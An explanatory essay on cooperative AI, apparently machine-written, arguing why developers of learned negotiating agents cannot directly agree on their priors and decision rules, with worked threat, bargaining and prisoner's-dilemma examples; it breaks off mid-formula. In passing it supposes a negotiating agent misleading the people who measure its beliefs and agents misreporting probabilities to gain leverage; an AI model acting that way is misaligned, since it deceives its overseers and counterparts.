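# Why the developers of learned AI agents cannot simply agree on the agents' priors and decision rules

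## The argument and its origin

Cooperative AI is a branch of AI research that studies how artificial agents acting for different people can work together, strike bargains and avoid harmful conflict. One of its problems concerns agents trained and deployed by separate developers, which may be companies, states or teams. Suppose two companies each train an agent to negotiate for them, and the two agents will later negotiate with each other over a contract or a patent. The companies have different interests, but neither wants the talks to end in a lawsuit that costs more than the contract or patent is worth. If the agents instead advised states on the use of weapons, failed talks could lead to war.

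According to an argument from the early 2020s, the developers of learned agents cannot directly agree beforehand on what their agents will assume about each other and which deals the agents will accept. The reason given is that nobody can open a trained neural network and read its assumptions or its standard for an acceptable deal.

### Policies, training and equilibrium

An agent's policy is the complete mapping from everything the agent has observed so far to what it does next. A programmer can write a policy by hand, as a list of instructions. In a learned policy, a neural network does the mapping. It takes in observations as numbers, applies a long series of multiplications and additions, and outputs an action or probabilities over actions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A large network has billions of weights, and an automatic procedure called training sets them all.

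Reinforcement learning scores the results of the agent's actions and adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Imitation learning adjusts the weights until the network's output resembles what a human demonstrator did. In both cases, the developer chooses the scores or examples, the practice environment and the practice partners. The resulting weights depend on those choices and partly on chance, since training usually starts from random weights.

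V₁(π₁, π₂) is the payoff that the first developer can expect when its agent runs policy π₁ and the second developer's agent runs π₂, and V₂(π₁, π₂) is the second developer's expected payoff. In game theory, the pair (π₁, π₂) is a Nash equilibrium if neither developer would gain by changing its own policy alone. For the first developer, this means that V₁(π₁, π₂) is at least as large as V₁(π′, π₂) for every alternative π′. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other available outcome would make one developer better off without making the other worse off.

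If everyone drives on the left, nobody gains by switching, and the same is true if everyone drives on the right. Both conventions are equilibria, and both are Pareto-optimal. If one driver keeps left and an oncoming driver keeps right, the outcome is neither an equilibrium nor Pareto-optimal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines conflict as any outcome that is not Pareto-optimal among parties whose interests partly overlap and partly diverge. This definition covers a ruinous lawsuit, and also a failure to make a deal that would have benefited both sides.

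### Developers as the players

The setting for the argument comes from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems. In one of its examples, the people overseeing two agents choose which policies to deploy and can bargain over the choice beforehand. The developers are therefore the players in a game, and the agents they deploy are their moves. They receive their payoffs over the whole time that the agents interact.

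In Clifton's sketch, the developers bargain over a welfare function, a formula w(π₁, π₂) that ranks joint outcomes by how good or fair they are for all parties together. The simplest one adds the two payoffs. Once the developers agree on a formula, they look for the pair of policies that maximises it, and each deploys one of the two. Each agent also checks whether the other has departed from the plan, and switches to a punishment policy if it has. If departures are visible and the punishment outweighs the gain from cheating, neither developer has a reason to deploy an agent that cheats, so the plan is an equilibrium and needs no court to enforce it.

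Even if developers agree on a welfare function, several pairs of policies may maximise it, and a policy from one pair can do terribly against a policy from another. Repeated interaction widens the choice further. By the folk theorems of game theory, roughly, when patient players meet repeatedly, any feasible division of average payoffs that gives each side more than it could secure alone can result from some equilibrium. A developer who knows only that its agent plays an equilibrium strategy therefore knows very little about how it will fare against an unfamiliar agent.

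In a two-player game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, Hammond and colleagues point out that an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a developer can perfect an agent without knowing which opponents it will face. An equilibrium strategy carries no such guarantee in negotiation, where the first agent's payoff, V₁, depends on the other agent's policy, π₂, as well as its own, π₁. Testing an agent against copies of itself is therefore poor evidence of how it will negotiate with another developer's agent, because the test leaves out π₂.

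Hammond and colleagues ran a small demonstration with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one copy on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the unmodified models. Because the researchers deliberately created the conflict, the figures illustrate the damage a mismatch can do but not how often separate training would produce one.

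Real negotiators also have private information, such as their own goals or whether a threat is a bluff. An agent's response to what it cannot see depends on its prior, the probabilities it assigns to possible facts before it has any evidence from the present encounter. The standard theory of such games assumes that the players know each other's priors, and usually that they share the same one. An agent's behaviour also depends on its decision rule, the procedure that turns its beliefs and goals into a choice, including which agreements to accept. For example, one agent may hold out for an equal split while another wants the largest total. If two developers could settle their agents' priors and decision rules in advance, they would remove much of the danger.

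### Torges's passage

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Torges asked what such an agreement would look like in practice. Developers who prefer not to merge their projects into one joint system can try to give their separate systems compatible features, and priors and decision rules would be the natural ones to choose. But Torges writes that direct coordination on them "will likely not be possible" with the machine learning methods of the time, because they "may only be represented implicitly in the learned policies of agents".

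He then says developers could more realistically agree on features of training, such as the reward structure and the learning environment, or on limits to the space of policies from which training selects. If a system comes in separable parts, they could agree on the part that handles bargaining.

Torges qualifies the claim with "likely" and "may". It covers only the machine learning of its day, and he allows that it might not apply to some systems with separable parts. He describes the whole article as a sketch and offers no experiment to support this passage. He also calls priors and decision rules idealisations. Real systems may have different beliefs and different procedures for deciding which commitments to believe and which bargains to take, without anything as tidy as a probability distribution underlying them.

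In an appendix to the same article, however, Torges suggests that developers might agree on, among other things, a welfare function for their systems to optimise jointly, common instructions for the people who approve or reject an agent's behaviour during training, and guidelines in ordinary language for high-stakes bargaining. A welfare function is about as explicit as a decision rule can be, so he evidently did not think that a network's implicit rule stops developers from writing one down. But they cannot count on the network to end up following the written rule.

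Clifton's agenda already described the idea that trained agents decide in ways nobody wrote down, and the limits of that idea. A "model-free" agent learns from streams of reward which actions to take, and its way of reasoning about consequences is a by-product that researchers have to work out afterwards. A "model-based" agent predicts the effects of its actions with an explicit model of the world. Clifton notes that in some model-based agents, the designer can directly specify which effects the agent considers. So the difficulty arises with particular ways of building agents, most of all model-free learning.

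### The argument in steps

Torges gets from premise to conclusion in a single sentence. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Separately built agents need compatible priors and compatible decision rules if they are to avoid costly conflict.
2. In a learned policy neither the prior nor the decision rule is explicit. No separate place in the network holds it, where a person could read it and change it with a predictable effect.
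3. Developers cannot directly agree on, set or check what is not explicit.
4. So developers who want compatible agents must work indirectly, through the inputs to training or through tests and inspection of the finished agents.

Torges does not state the third step, which is the most doubtful of the four. It also treats agreeing on a probability, setting it in a network and checking it as one activity. Two developers can agree in writing on the probability their agents should give to a threat's being real without being able to set that probability in a network. Checking it may be easier than setting it, just as anyone with a stopwatch can measure a person's reaction time even though it isn't written anywhere in the brain.

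**Compatibility (step 1).** Torges's own evidence comes from studies of people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. He cites evidence that average offers are usually 42 to 48 percent among Western university students but range from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. He also cites a review in which most studies found less cooperation between cultures than within them, but he considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers alone would produce the same result.

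Experiments on trained agents are more directly relevant. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compared how agents performed with the partners they had trained with (self-play) and with partners trained separately (cross-play). In games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In bargaining games with several Pareto-optimal equilibria, each better for a different side, cross-play results were slightly worse than self-play results when the agents optimised the same welfare function, and much worse when they optimised different ones.

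Recent language models fail at simpler tasks. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and show the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. With no prior convention about the light, the sensible choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees a net gain of 5 points. Pairs of different models averaged well below that. In one failed round, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean the cat, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean the dog, and each described its own reading as the usual or natural one in its written reasoning. The players in this game have the same interests, so the result is evidence about mismatched conventions but doesn't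 show how the models would handle a conflict of interests.

However, *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found that mixed pairs of models often did better in negotiations than pairs of the same model. Under competitive conditions, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini together reached a joint efficiency of 79.8 percent, compared with 63.7 percent for two copies of Sonnet 4.5 and 68.2 percent for two copies of GPT-5 Mini. The advantage shrank as the two sides' goals became more aligned. Agents still need to be compatible, but these results undercut the assumption that agents from different developers won't be. Models that learned from much the same human writing may share more conventions than small networks that each learned one game from scratch.

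**Implicitness (step 2).** In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small language models strings of random letters and asked how many places in the alphabet the original text had been shifted. There was no original text, so all 26 answers were equally plausible. The models still favoured some shifts over others, and each had its own pattern. Cheng and colleagues stress that the prior they recover summarises behaviour and does not represent an explicit object stored in the model. That agrees with the argument, but it is a caution about their method, and they did not search the networks for a stored prior.

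**Agreeing, setting and checking (step 3).** The same experiment also counts against the claim that developers cannot check what is implicit, since it measures a prior that nobody wrote down. Smolin and Wilder (2026) go further in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 different questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three fields, one of them a party game in which players hide their roles. From some of the answers they inferred one number per case, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the prediction ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes probes meant to infer a model's beliefs and preferences from its internal activity as it moves through a grid. No model in any of this work stood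 to gain by misleading the people who measured it, but a developer's negotiating agent might.

Setting an implicit rule also looks less hopeless than it did in 2021. When Hayler and colleagues gave their agents a shared text of general coordination principles, pairs of different models in the cat-and-dog game consistently took the safe 5 points. The text changed the agents' behaviour without anyone having to find the convention in their weights.

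**Indirect routes (step 4).** Stastny and colleagues ran one learning algorithm repeatedly on the same bargaining game. Different runs settled on different Pareto-optimal outcomes, and agents from different runs failed to cooperate with each other. Developers who had agreed on the algorithm and the game would still have had incompatible agents.

Torges suggests testing systems in tournaments between laboratories, or requiring developers to test each new system against existing ones in a sealed environment. He sees a drawback in the second idea because later developers would have to adapt to whichever agent came first, which gives every developer a reason to hurry.

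## Priors: how different starting beliefs lead to conflict

Suppose one company's agent demands a fee for the use of a patent and threatens to sue if the other company won't pay. The other company's agent can't tell whether the threat is real. Its prior includes the chance it gives such threats of being real, say 5 percent, before it has any evidence about this one.

An agent uses evidence to update its prior to a new probability, called a credence or a posterior. Suppose the agent learns that the first company has hired trial lawyers, and that companies do so before 80 percent of real threats and 40 percent of bluffs. By Bayes' rule, its new probability that the threat is real is (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4), or a little under 0.1. An agent that started at 0.3 would reach about 0.46 on the same evidence, so the two would still disagree even though both reasoned correctly.

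A prior is different from a goal and from a model of the game, which is an agent's picture of who the players are, what they can do and what they stand to gain or lose. Two agents may assign the same probability to the threat being real but respond differently because one has more to lose from a lawsuit. An agent that takes the demand for an opening offer, with no notion that it could be a threat, has no probability of a real threat to compare with another agent's. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) mentions this harder case in a footnote and sets it aside to focus on priors.

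Clifton argues that many different priors may be reasonable, especially about another agent's private information, which is hard to learn by watching that agent. Developers could therefore agree on one of these priors without asking an agent to believe anything absurd. Choosing a prior may still seem odd, since people normally change their beliefs only when they get new evidence. Game theory assumes that each player has a prior, but a trained network may not have one.

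### Games with private information

The economist John Harsanyi worked out the standard treatment of such games in the 1960s. Each player has a type, which stands for whatever that player knows and the others don't. In the patent dispute, the threatening agent's type is either "committed to suing" or "bluffing". In Harsanyi's method, as *Data as Commodity* (2025) describes it, chance draws everyone's types from a single probability distribution, the common prior. Each player then learns its own type and uses the common prior to work out how likely the other players' types are.

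A strategy specifies what a player does as each of its possible types. Write s₁(τ₁) for what player 1 does as type τ₁, and P(τ₂ | τ₁) for the probability that type τ₁ of player 1 gives to player 2's being type τ₂. The strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every type τ₁ and every alternative action a,

Σ P(τ₂ | τ₁) V₁(s₁(τ₁), s₂(τ₂)) ≥ Σ P(τ₂ | τ₁) V₁(a, s₂(τ₂)),

where both sums run over all the types of player 2, and if the same holds with the players swapped. In words, no type of either player can expect to gain by acting differently, given its beliefs about the other player's type.

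If two players share a prior, their beliefs can differ only because they have seen different things. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows how to check whether two people's beliefs could have come from one prior. Its example has five possible states, *a* to *e*. One person knows only that the state is *d* or *e* and gives each a probability of 1/2, so a common prior would have to make *d* and *e* equally likely. The other person knows only that the state is *a* or *b* and thinks *a* has a probability of 2/3, so the prior would have to make *a* twice as likely as *b*. Each belief adds an equation that the prior must satisfy. The equations in the example have a solution, but when there is none, differences in information cannot explain the disagreement.

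Economists have long argued about the assumption that people share a common prior. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their probabilities, when the theory of rational choice they relied on derives both separately for each person. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then those probabilities must be equal. But apparently rational people disagree in public all the time, which Morris considered perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors (quoted in Lederman, *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*).

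Aumann defended the assumption of common priors by arguing that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. Hanson (2006) argues that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. But even Aumann granted that the assumption doesn't follow from Bayesian reasoning alone, as *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) points out. Developers can't rely much on his defence, because it concerns ideally rational agents, and theirs may fall short of that. They also can't predict from theory how much separately built agents will differ. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, complain that models with different priors put almost no constraints on how one agent's beliefs relate to another's.

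Clifton writes that Bayesian Nash equilibrium requires a common prior, which is the textbook definition. But *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2025) proves that equilibria can exist when the players' beliefs don't come from a common prior.

An equilibrium of that kind can still be costly. Suppose two companies dispute damages of 100, and a trial would cost each of them 10. The plaintiff's agent estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.8, and the defendant's agent estimates it at 0.4. Each agent knows the other's estimate and attributes the difference to different priors. The plaintiff expects to net 70 from a trial and won't settle for less, while the defendant expects to lose 50 and won't pay more, so they go to court and spend a total of 20. If both agents used the same probability, whatever it was, there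 would be a range of settlements 20 wide that both companies preferred to a trial.

### A threat in numbers

In Clifton's example, conflict occurs because one agent misjudges what the other believes. An agent called Threatener demands resources from an agent called Target. Some threateners can bind themselves to carry out a threat and others can't, and Target doesn't know which kind it faces. If Threatener carries out the threat, both get their worst outcome.

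Clifton states the conditions in symbols, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers. In this example, Target loses 10 if it gives in. If it refuses, it loses 100 if the threat is real and nothing if it is a bluff. If Target assigns probability p to the threat being real, it expects to lose 100p by refusing, so it gives in only if p is above 0.1.

Threatener knows whether it can bind itself, but it has to estimate the probability that Target assigns to this, because it will commit to the threat only if it expects Target to give in. Suppose Threatener assumes that Target's probability is 0.3. It expects Target to compare an average loss of 30 with a payment of 10, and to pay, so it commits. But Target's probability is really 0.05, so Target compares an average loss of 5 with a payment of 10, and refuses. Threatener can't back out, so it carries out the threat and Target loses 100.

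Threatener has to carry out a threat only when its estimate of Target's probability is above 0.1 and the actual probability is below 0.1. This can't happen if the two agents use the same probability. If they both use 0.3, Target pays. If they both use 0.05, Threatener doesn't commit.

A shared probability doesn't protect Target from extortion, however. Target's developer wants it to be below 0.1 and Threatener's developer wants it to be above 0.1, so choosing it is itself a bargaining problem. Both developers would still be better off with either choice than with the mismatch.

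The example also shows that having the same prior as another agent is different from knowing that agent's prior. If Threatener knew that Target's probability was 0.05, it wouldn't commit, whatever probability it would have assigned in Target's place. And if both agents would assign a probability of 0.05 to such threats being real, but Threatener wrongly thought Target's figure was 0.3, it would commit. Lederman makes the same distinction about Aumann's theorem, which requires people to have common knowledge of which prior they share. Developers who gave their agents a common prior would therefore also have to ensure that each agent relied on the other having it.

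Clifton's example simplifies by assuming that both agents know how much the threat would harm Target, that Threatener acts as if its estimate were certain, and that the agents meet only once. More importantly, the "prior" in the example is the probability Target holds when Threatener makes the threat, after accounting for any evidence Target already has. Agents that start with the same prior can have different probabilities by then.

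Suppose someone may have leaked a memo to Target suggesting that the threat is real. Both agents start with these probabilities:

| | Target has seen the memo | Target has not seen the memo |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is real | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| The threat is a bluff | 0.28 | 0.57 |

Suppose also that bluffers make the same demand, so Target learns nothing from the demand. If Target has seen the memo, its probability that the threat is real is 0.12 / 0.40, or 0.3, and it gives in. If it hasn't, its probability is 0.03 / 0.60, or 0.05, and it refuses. A Threatener that can bind itself doesn't know whether Target has seen the memo, but its probability that Target has is 0.12 / 0.15, or 0.8. If it would gain 10 from a payment and lose 20 by carrying out the threat, it gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average by committing. So it commits, and one time in five it has to carry out the threat, even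 though the two agents have the same prior and both know that they do. Hammond and colleagues list information asymmetries and commitment problems as separate sources of risk between AI agents, and a common prior doesn't remove either of them.

### Why evidence may not remove the difference

Economists often justify common priors by saying that people who share enough experience will come to agree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, examined that claim with a model of two Bayesian learners who start from different priors. In models of this kind, if the learners are even slightly unsure how the evidence relates to the truth, their beliefs can stay far apart however much evidence they share. For example, if a company drops a small lawsuit, one agent may conclude that the company never means its threats, and another that it is saving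 its money for a bigger case.

*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) describes a related difficulty. A model of another agent is unidentifiable if a different model predicts exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of data from that setting can show which is right. Clifton's example is the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers a split and a Responder accepts or refuses it. A Responder who keeps refusing low offers may dislike unfairness, or may be building a reputation to get better offers later.

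In Clifton's model, with a pot of 100, the Responder regards any offer below 40 as unfair. Accepting an unfair offer lowers its payoff by F because of resentment, and refusing one raises its expected future gains by I, so it accepts an unfair offer only if the offer is larger than F + I. F is 15 and I is 5 in a fairness model of the Responder, while F is 5 and I is 15 in a reputation model. Since F + I is 20 in both, both models predict that the Responder will refuse offers below 20 and accept offers above 20. Watching a thousand such games will therefore not change the probability that a Proposer assigns to either model.

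The Proposer then plays the Responder once, and both know that there will be no later games, so reputation no longer matters and the Responder accepts any offer above F. An offer just over 15 is safe because the Responder accepts it under either model, and it leaves the Proposer almost 85. An offer just over 5 leaves the Proposer almost 95 if the reputation model is right and nothing if the fairness model is right. A Proposer who thinks the models equally likely values the low offer at about 47.5 and makes the safe one. A Proposer who gives the reputation model a probability of 0.9 values the low offer at about 85.5 and makes it. In Clifton's example the fairness model is true, so the Responder refuses the low offer and both get nothing.

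Clifton says he chose the 0.9 prior to produce a bad outcome. That prior is barely high enough, since the low offer looks better only to a Proposer who gives the reputation model a probability above 85/95, or about 0.895. The result also depends on where the data come from. A single game with an offer of 10, which both players knew would not be repeated, would show which model is right, because the Responder would accept under the reputation model and refuse under the fairness model. Developers could run tests like that before deployment. For a serious threat, though, the most informative test may be to refuse it and see what happens, which everyone is trying to avoid.

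Clifton adds that agents sometimes hide their private information on purpose. An agent that would accept a bad deal may refuse a few, even though refusing leaves it worse off, so that others believe it would never accept one. He suggests two broad remedies. One is to give agents good priors from the start, which is what the developers were already trying to agree on. The other is to make agents able to weigh many models of a counterpart at once.

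### An agreed formula for a shared probability

Developers might try to give their agents a common probability by having each agent report its own and averaging the reports. Clifton points out that this would reward misreporting. Suppose both agents privately think there is a 0.15 chance that a threat is real. If both report honestly, the average is 0.15 and Target has to pay. If Target reports 0 instead, the average falls to 0.075, and Threatener has no reason to commit. Threatener, in turn, has an incentive to report a high number.

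Clifton proposes that the developers instead agree beforehand on a loss function, a formula L(p, H) that measures how badly a probability p fits H, the data that both agents have observed. When a dangerous dispute arises, both agents work out which p gives the smallest loss and use that one. Suppose the shared data contain 40 earlier cases in which someone refused a similar threat, and the threatener carried it out in 6 of them. If the formula adds up (1 − p)² for each threat carried out and p² for each one not carried out, the loss is smallest when p is 6/40, or 0.15. The agents can't misreport anything because they don't have to report anything, and the developers don't need to agree on the rest of how their agents learn.

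Developers could still disagree about which cases the formula should count. Suppose 20 of the 40 cases involved companies of similar size, and the threatener carried out the threat in only one of them. A formula that counted only those 20 cases would give 0.05, and Target would no longer pay. Developers who don't know whether their agents will make threats or receive them may find it easier to agree on a formula than the agents would during a dispute. An agent could also influence the data by publicly carrying out a few threats that do it little harm, which would raise the probability the formula gives in later disputes. And the method works only if the agents ignore their private information. If Target has seen the memo and acts on it, the two agents no longer use the same probability.

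Clifton doesn't settle how agents would decide when to use such a procedure. He speculates that a Threatener who saw a serious chance of a mismatch might prefer to use the procedure. Developers also can't count on a trained network to follow the formula, just as they can't count on it to follow a written welfare function.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Threatener's choice depends on what it believes about Target's belief. If Target tries to work out why Threatener made the threat, Target needs a belief about what Threatener believes Target believes, and so on. In the comments on Clifton's post, Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, argued that two agents can't both have complete Bayesian beliefs about each other. Agent A's belief about agent B would include B's belief about A, so A would have a Bayesian belief about itself. Shah called this impossible, then revised that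 to "usually impossible".

Michael Dennis, another AI researcher, replied that there is a common way around this. Each agent assigns probabilities to the same list of possible worlds, and each world includes all the agents' memories as well as the outside facts. The memo table is a small list of this kind, with four worlds. Target's belief about the threat follows from the table and from whether it remembers seeing the memo. Threatener's belief about Target's belief, a 0.8 chance that Target's probability is 0.3, follows from the same table. Nobody has to write out an endless series of beliefs, but the agents do need a common list of worlds, or at least lists that can be combined into one.

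Clifton agreed and said game theory avoids the regress by specifying a common prior. Someone then has to choose that prior, which is the problem he started with. Dennis answered that a common list of worlds is enough. Even if the agents have different priors over those worlds, "what A believes that B believes about A" has a definite meaning at every level. A common prior makes the reasoning easier because much of the hierarchy of beliefs collapses.

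Dennis seems to be right that the regress is not a logical obstacle. However, real agents need more computation and evidence to deal with it, because an agent that reasons through more levels has more models of its counterpart to compare, and several of them may fit the same behaviour. Shah preferred to describe the whole difficulty as an agent not knowing who its partner is.

Agreeing on a list of worlds still matters in practice. If one agent's list contains no world in which the patent demand is a threat, its developer can't give it a shared probability that the threat is real.

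## Decision rules: how two reasonable rules can clash

Two agents can agree about every fact and probability and still end up in conflict because they use different decision rules. These rules include at least three things. An agent's welfare function determines which of several good deals it will accept. Its response rule determines what it does when it thinks the other side has broken a deal. Its decision theory determines which consequences of a choice it considers. Two agents can match on one of these and differ on another, so developers who want compatible agents may have to agree on all three.

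### Choosing among fair deals

In the game of Bach or Stravinsky (older papers call it Battle of the Sexes), two players each choose a concert without consulting the other. Both would rather go together, but they have different favourites. Stastny and colleagues use an asymmetric version. If both agents choose Bach, Agent 1 gets 4 and Agent 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

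Going to Bach together and going to Stravinsky together are both Pareto-optimal equilibria. Suppose each developer tells its agent to choose the fairest outcome for the pair, whichever side that favours. A utilitarian welfare function adds the payoffs, which come to 5 for Bach and 4 for Stravinsky, so it selects Bach. An egalitarian one uses only the smaller payoff, which is 1 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky, so it selects Stravinsky.

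John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 picks the option with the largest product of the agents' payoffs. Both concerts score 4, but the agents could also toss a coin that both can see. If they go to Bach with probability p, Agent 1 expects 2 + 2p and Agent 2 expects 2 − p. The product, 4 + 2p − 2p², is largest when p is 1/2, so a fair coin scores 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, more than either concert. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Agent 1 could get at most 4 and Agent 2 at most 2, and the fair coin gives each of them three quarters of that.

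| Welfare function | What it looks for | Choice | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Largest V₁ + V₂ | Bach | 4 and 1 |
| Egalitarian | Largest payoff for whoever gets less | Stravinsky | 2 and 2 |
| Nash | Largest V₁ × V₂ | Fair coin | 3 and 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each player's best payoff | Fair coin | 3 and 1.5 |

If Agent 1 is utilitarian and Agent 2 is egalitarian, Agent 1 goes to Bach, Agent 2 goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing. If the agents swap rules, each chooses the concert that the other prefers and they still miss each other, so selfishness isn't the cause.

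In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) gives the example of one side that considers the Nash solution fair and another that prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky. The two solutions agree in the game above, but they would differ if Agent 1's payoff from Bach were 6 instead of 4. The Nash solution would then choose Bach with probability 3/4, and Kalai–Smorodinsky would choose it with probability 4/7. Agent 2's expected payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1.25 under Nash or 1.43 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, although no outcome would be worse for either agent. The egalitarian rule would still give Agent 2 a payoff of 2.

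A different weakness of the utilitarian and egalitarian rules is that they need both sides' payoffs on one scale. Suppose the developers measured Agent 1's payoffs in a unit three times as large. Bach would be worth 1.33 to Agent 1 and 1 to Agent 2, and Stravinsky 0.67 and 2. The utilitarian rule would then select Stravinsky, and an egalitarian rule choosing between the two concerts would select Bach. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would still choose the fair coin. So developers who had agreed to "maximise the total" would still have to agree on how to measure each side's potential gains, and each would have a reason to misstate its own.

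Agreement is easier in a symmetric game. If the payoffs were (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, flipping a fair coin would give each agent 2.5 on average, and no impartial welfare function (one that ignores which player is which) would rank another outcome higher. Welfare functions also rule out some bad deals in asymmetric games. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, the agents choose between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, but no impartial welfare function would select (1, 11). Developers who agreed only that their agents should be fair would rule out such deals, but the agents could still fail to agree on whether to choose (4, 1) or (2, 2).

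### Responding to a broken deal

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version used here, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose two agents play ten rounds and both intend to cooperate. Agent 1 plays tit-for-tat, copying Agent 2's move from the previous round, but defects by mistake in round 3. If Agent 2 overlooks a first offence, cooperation continues, and Agent 1 finishes with 32 points and Agent 2 with 27. If Agent 2 uses a grim trigger, which answers any defection by defecting for ever, each finishes with 17. Both of Agent 2's possible rules are reasonable, because overlooking a first offence limits the damage from accidents and threatening severe punishment discourages cheating. But a developer who had tested an agent only with forgiving partners might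 not worry much about an occasional mistake.

A response rule also needs a test for whether the other side has broken the deal. Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a set of compliant policies, a test for departures from them, and a policy for punishing those departures. An agent that bases the test on its own welfare function may mistake a different idea of fairness for cheating.

Baumann argues that punishments should be proportionate and that agents should avoid grim triggers, so that some cooperation survives when two agents disagree about what is fair. Some language models seem to punish more harshly. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 permanently switched to defecting after its partner defected once, even if the partner later cooperated.

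In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In games of cooperation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. Google's Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6 and 0.3 percent of the time. Affonso likens Claude's pattern to tit-for-tat and Gemini's to a grim trigger. These figures can't really distinguish the two strategies, because both defect in the round after the opponent defects and differ in what they do once the opponent cooperates again.

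### Which consequences count

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once. Their developers trained them in similar ways, so each agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the other will make the same choice.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory judges an option by the results it should expect if it learned that it had chosen that option. It expects 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice causes. Its choice has no effect on its partner's, however alike they are. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating yields 3q on average and defecting yields 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is better whatever q is, so this agent defects.

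Two evidential agents get 3 each, and two causal agents get 1 each. If an evidential agent meets a causal one, the evidential agent gets 0 and the causal one gets 5. That result is Pareto-optimal, since any change would hurt the causal agent, so it isn't a conflict as Hammond and colleagues use the word. But it probably won't last. An evidential agent cooperates in this game only if it thinks the chance that its partner will make the same choice is above 5/7, about 71 percent. Once it learns how its partner reasons, its estimate drops, so it defects too and both get 1.

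Agents that share a decision theory can also clash if their beliefs differ. If both use evidential decision theory, but one puts the chance of a match at 0.9 and the other puts it at 0.6, the first cooperates and the second defects. The developers would need to coordinate both the agents' decision theory and the agents' beliefs about each other.

Some language models cooperate in this kind of situation. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that each was playing a copy of itself, and most did better in a one-round prisoner's dilemma than two defectors would. But a model that cooperates out of general habit would get the same result without reasoning about similarity.

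### Four games and two learning algorithms

Stastny and colleagues tested whether differences between welfare functions cause trained agents to fail to cooperate. They used four games. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. Taking a coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The pair therefore does best if each player collects only its own colour.

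The remaining two games are bargaining problems, where the players prefer different equilibria. One is the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, repeated many times. The other is a new version of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at once. The players can take a "cooperation coin" only by stepping onto it together, and one of them gains more from it. Only the player of the matching colour can take a "disagreement coin". The players get the largest total payoff by always taking the cooperation coin. Under a welfare function that also gives weight to equality, the player who gains less can sometimes take a disagreement coin without being punished.

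The researchers used two learning algorithms. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters (θ₁ for Agent 1) in whatever direction raises its own payoff, and treats its partner as fixed. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, also takes account of the fact that the partner is learning. It changes θ₁ by

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

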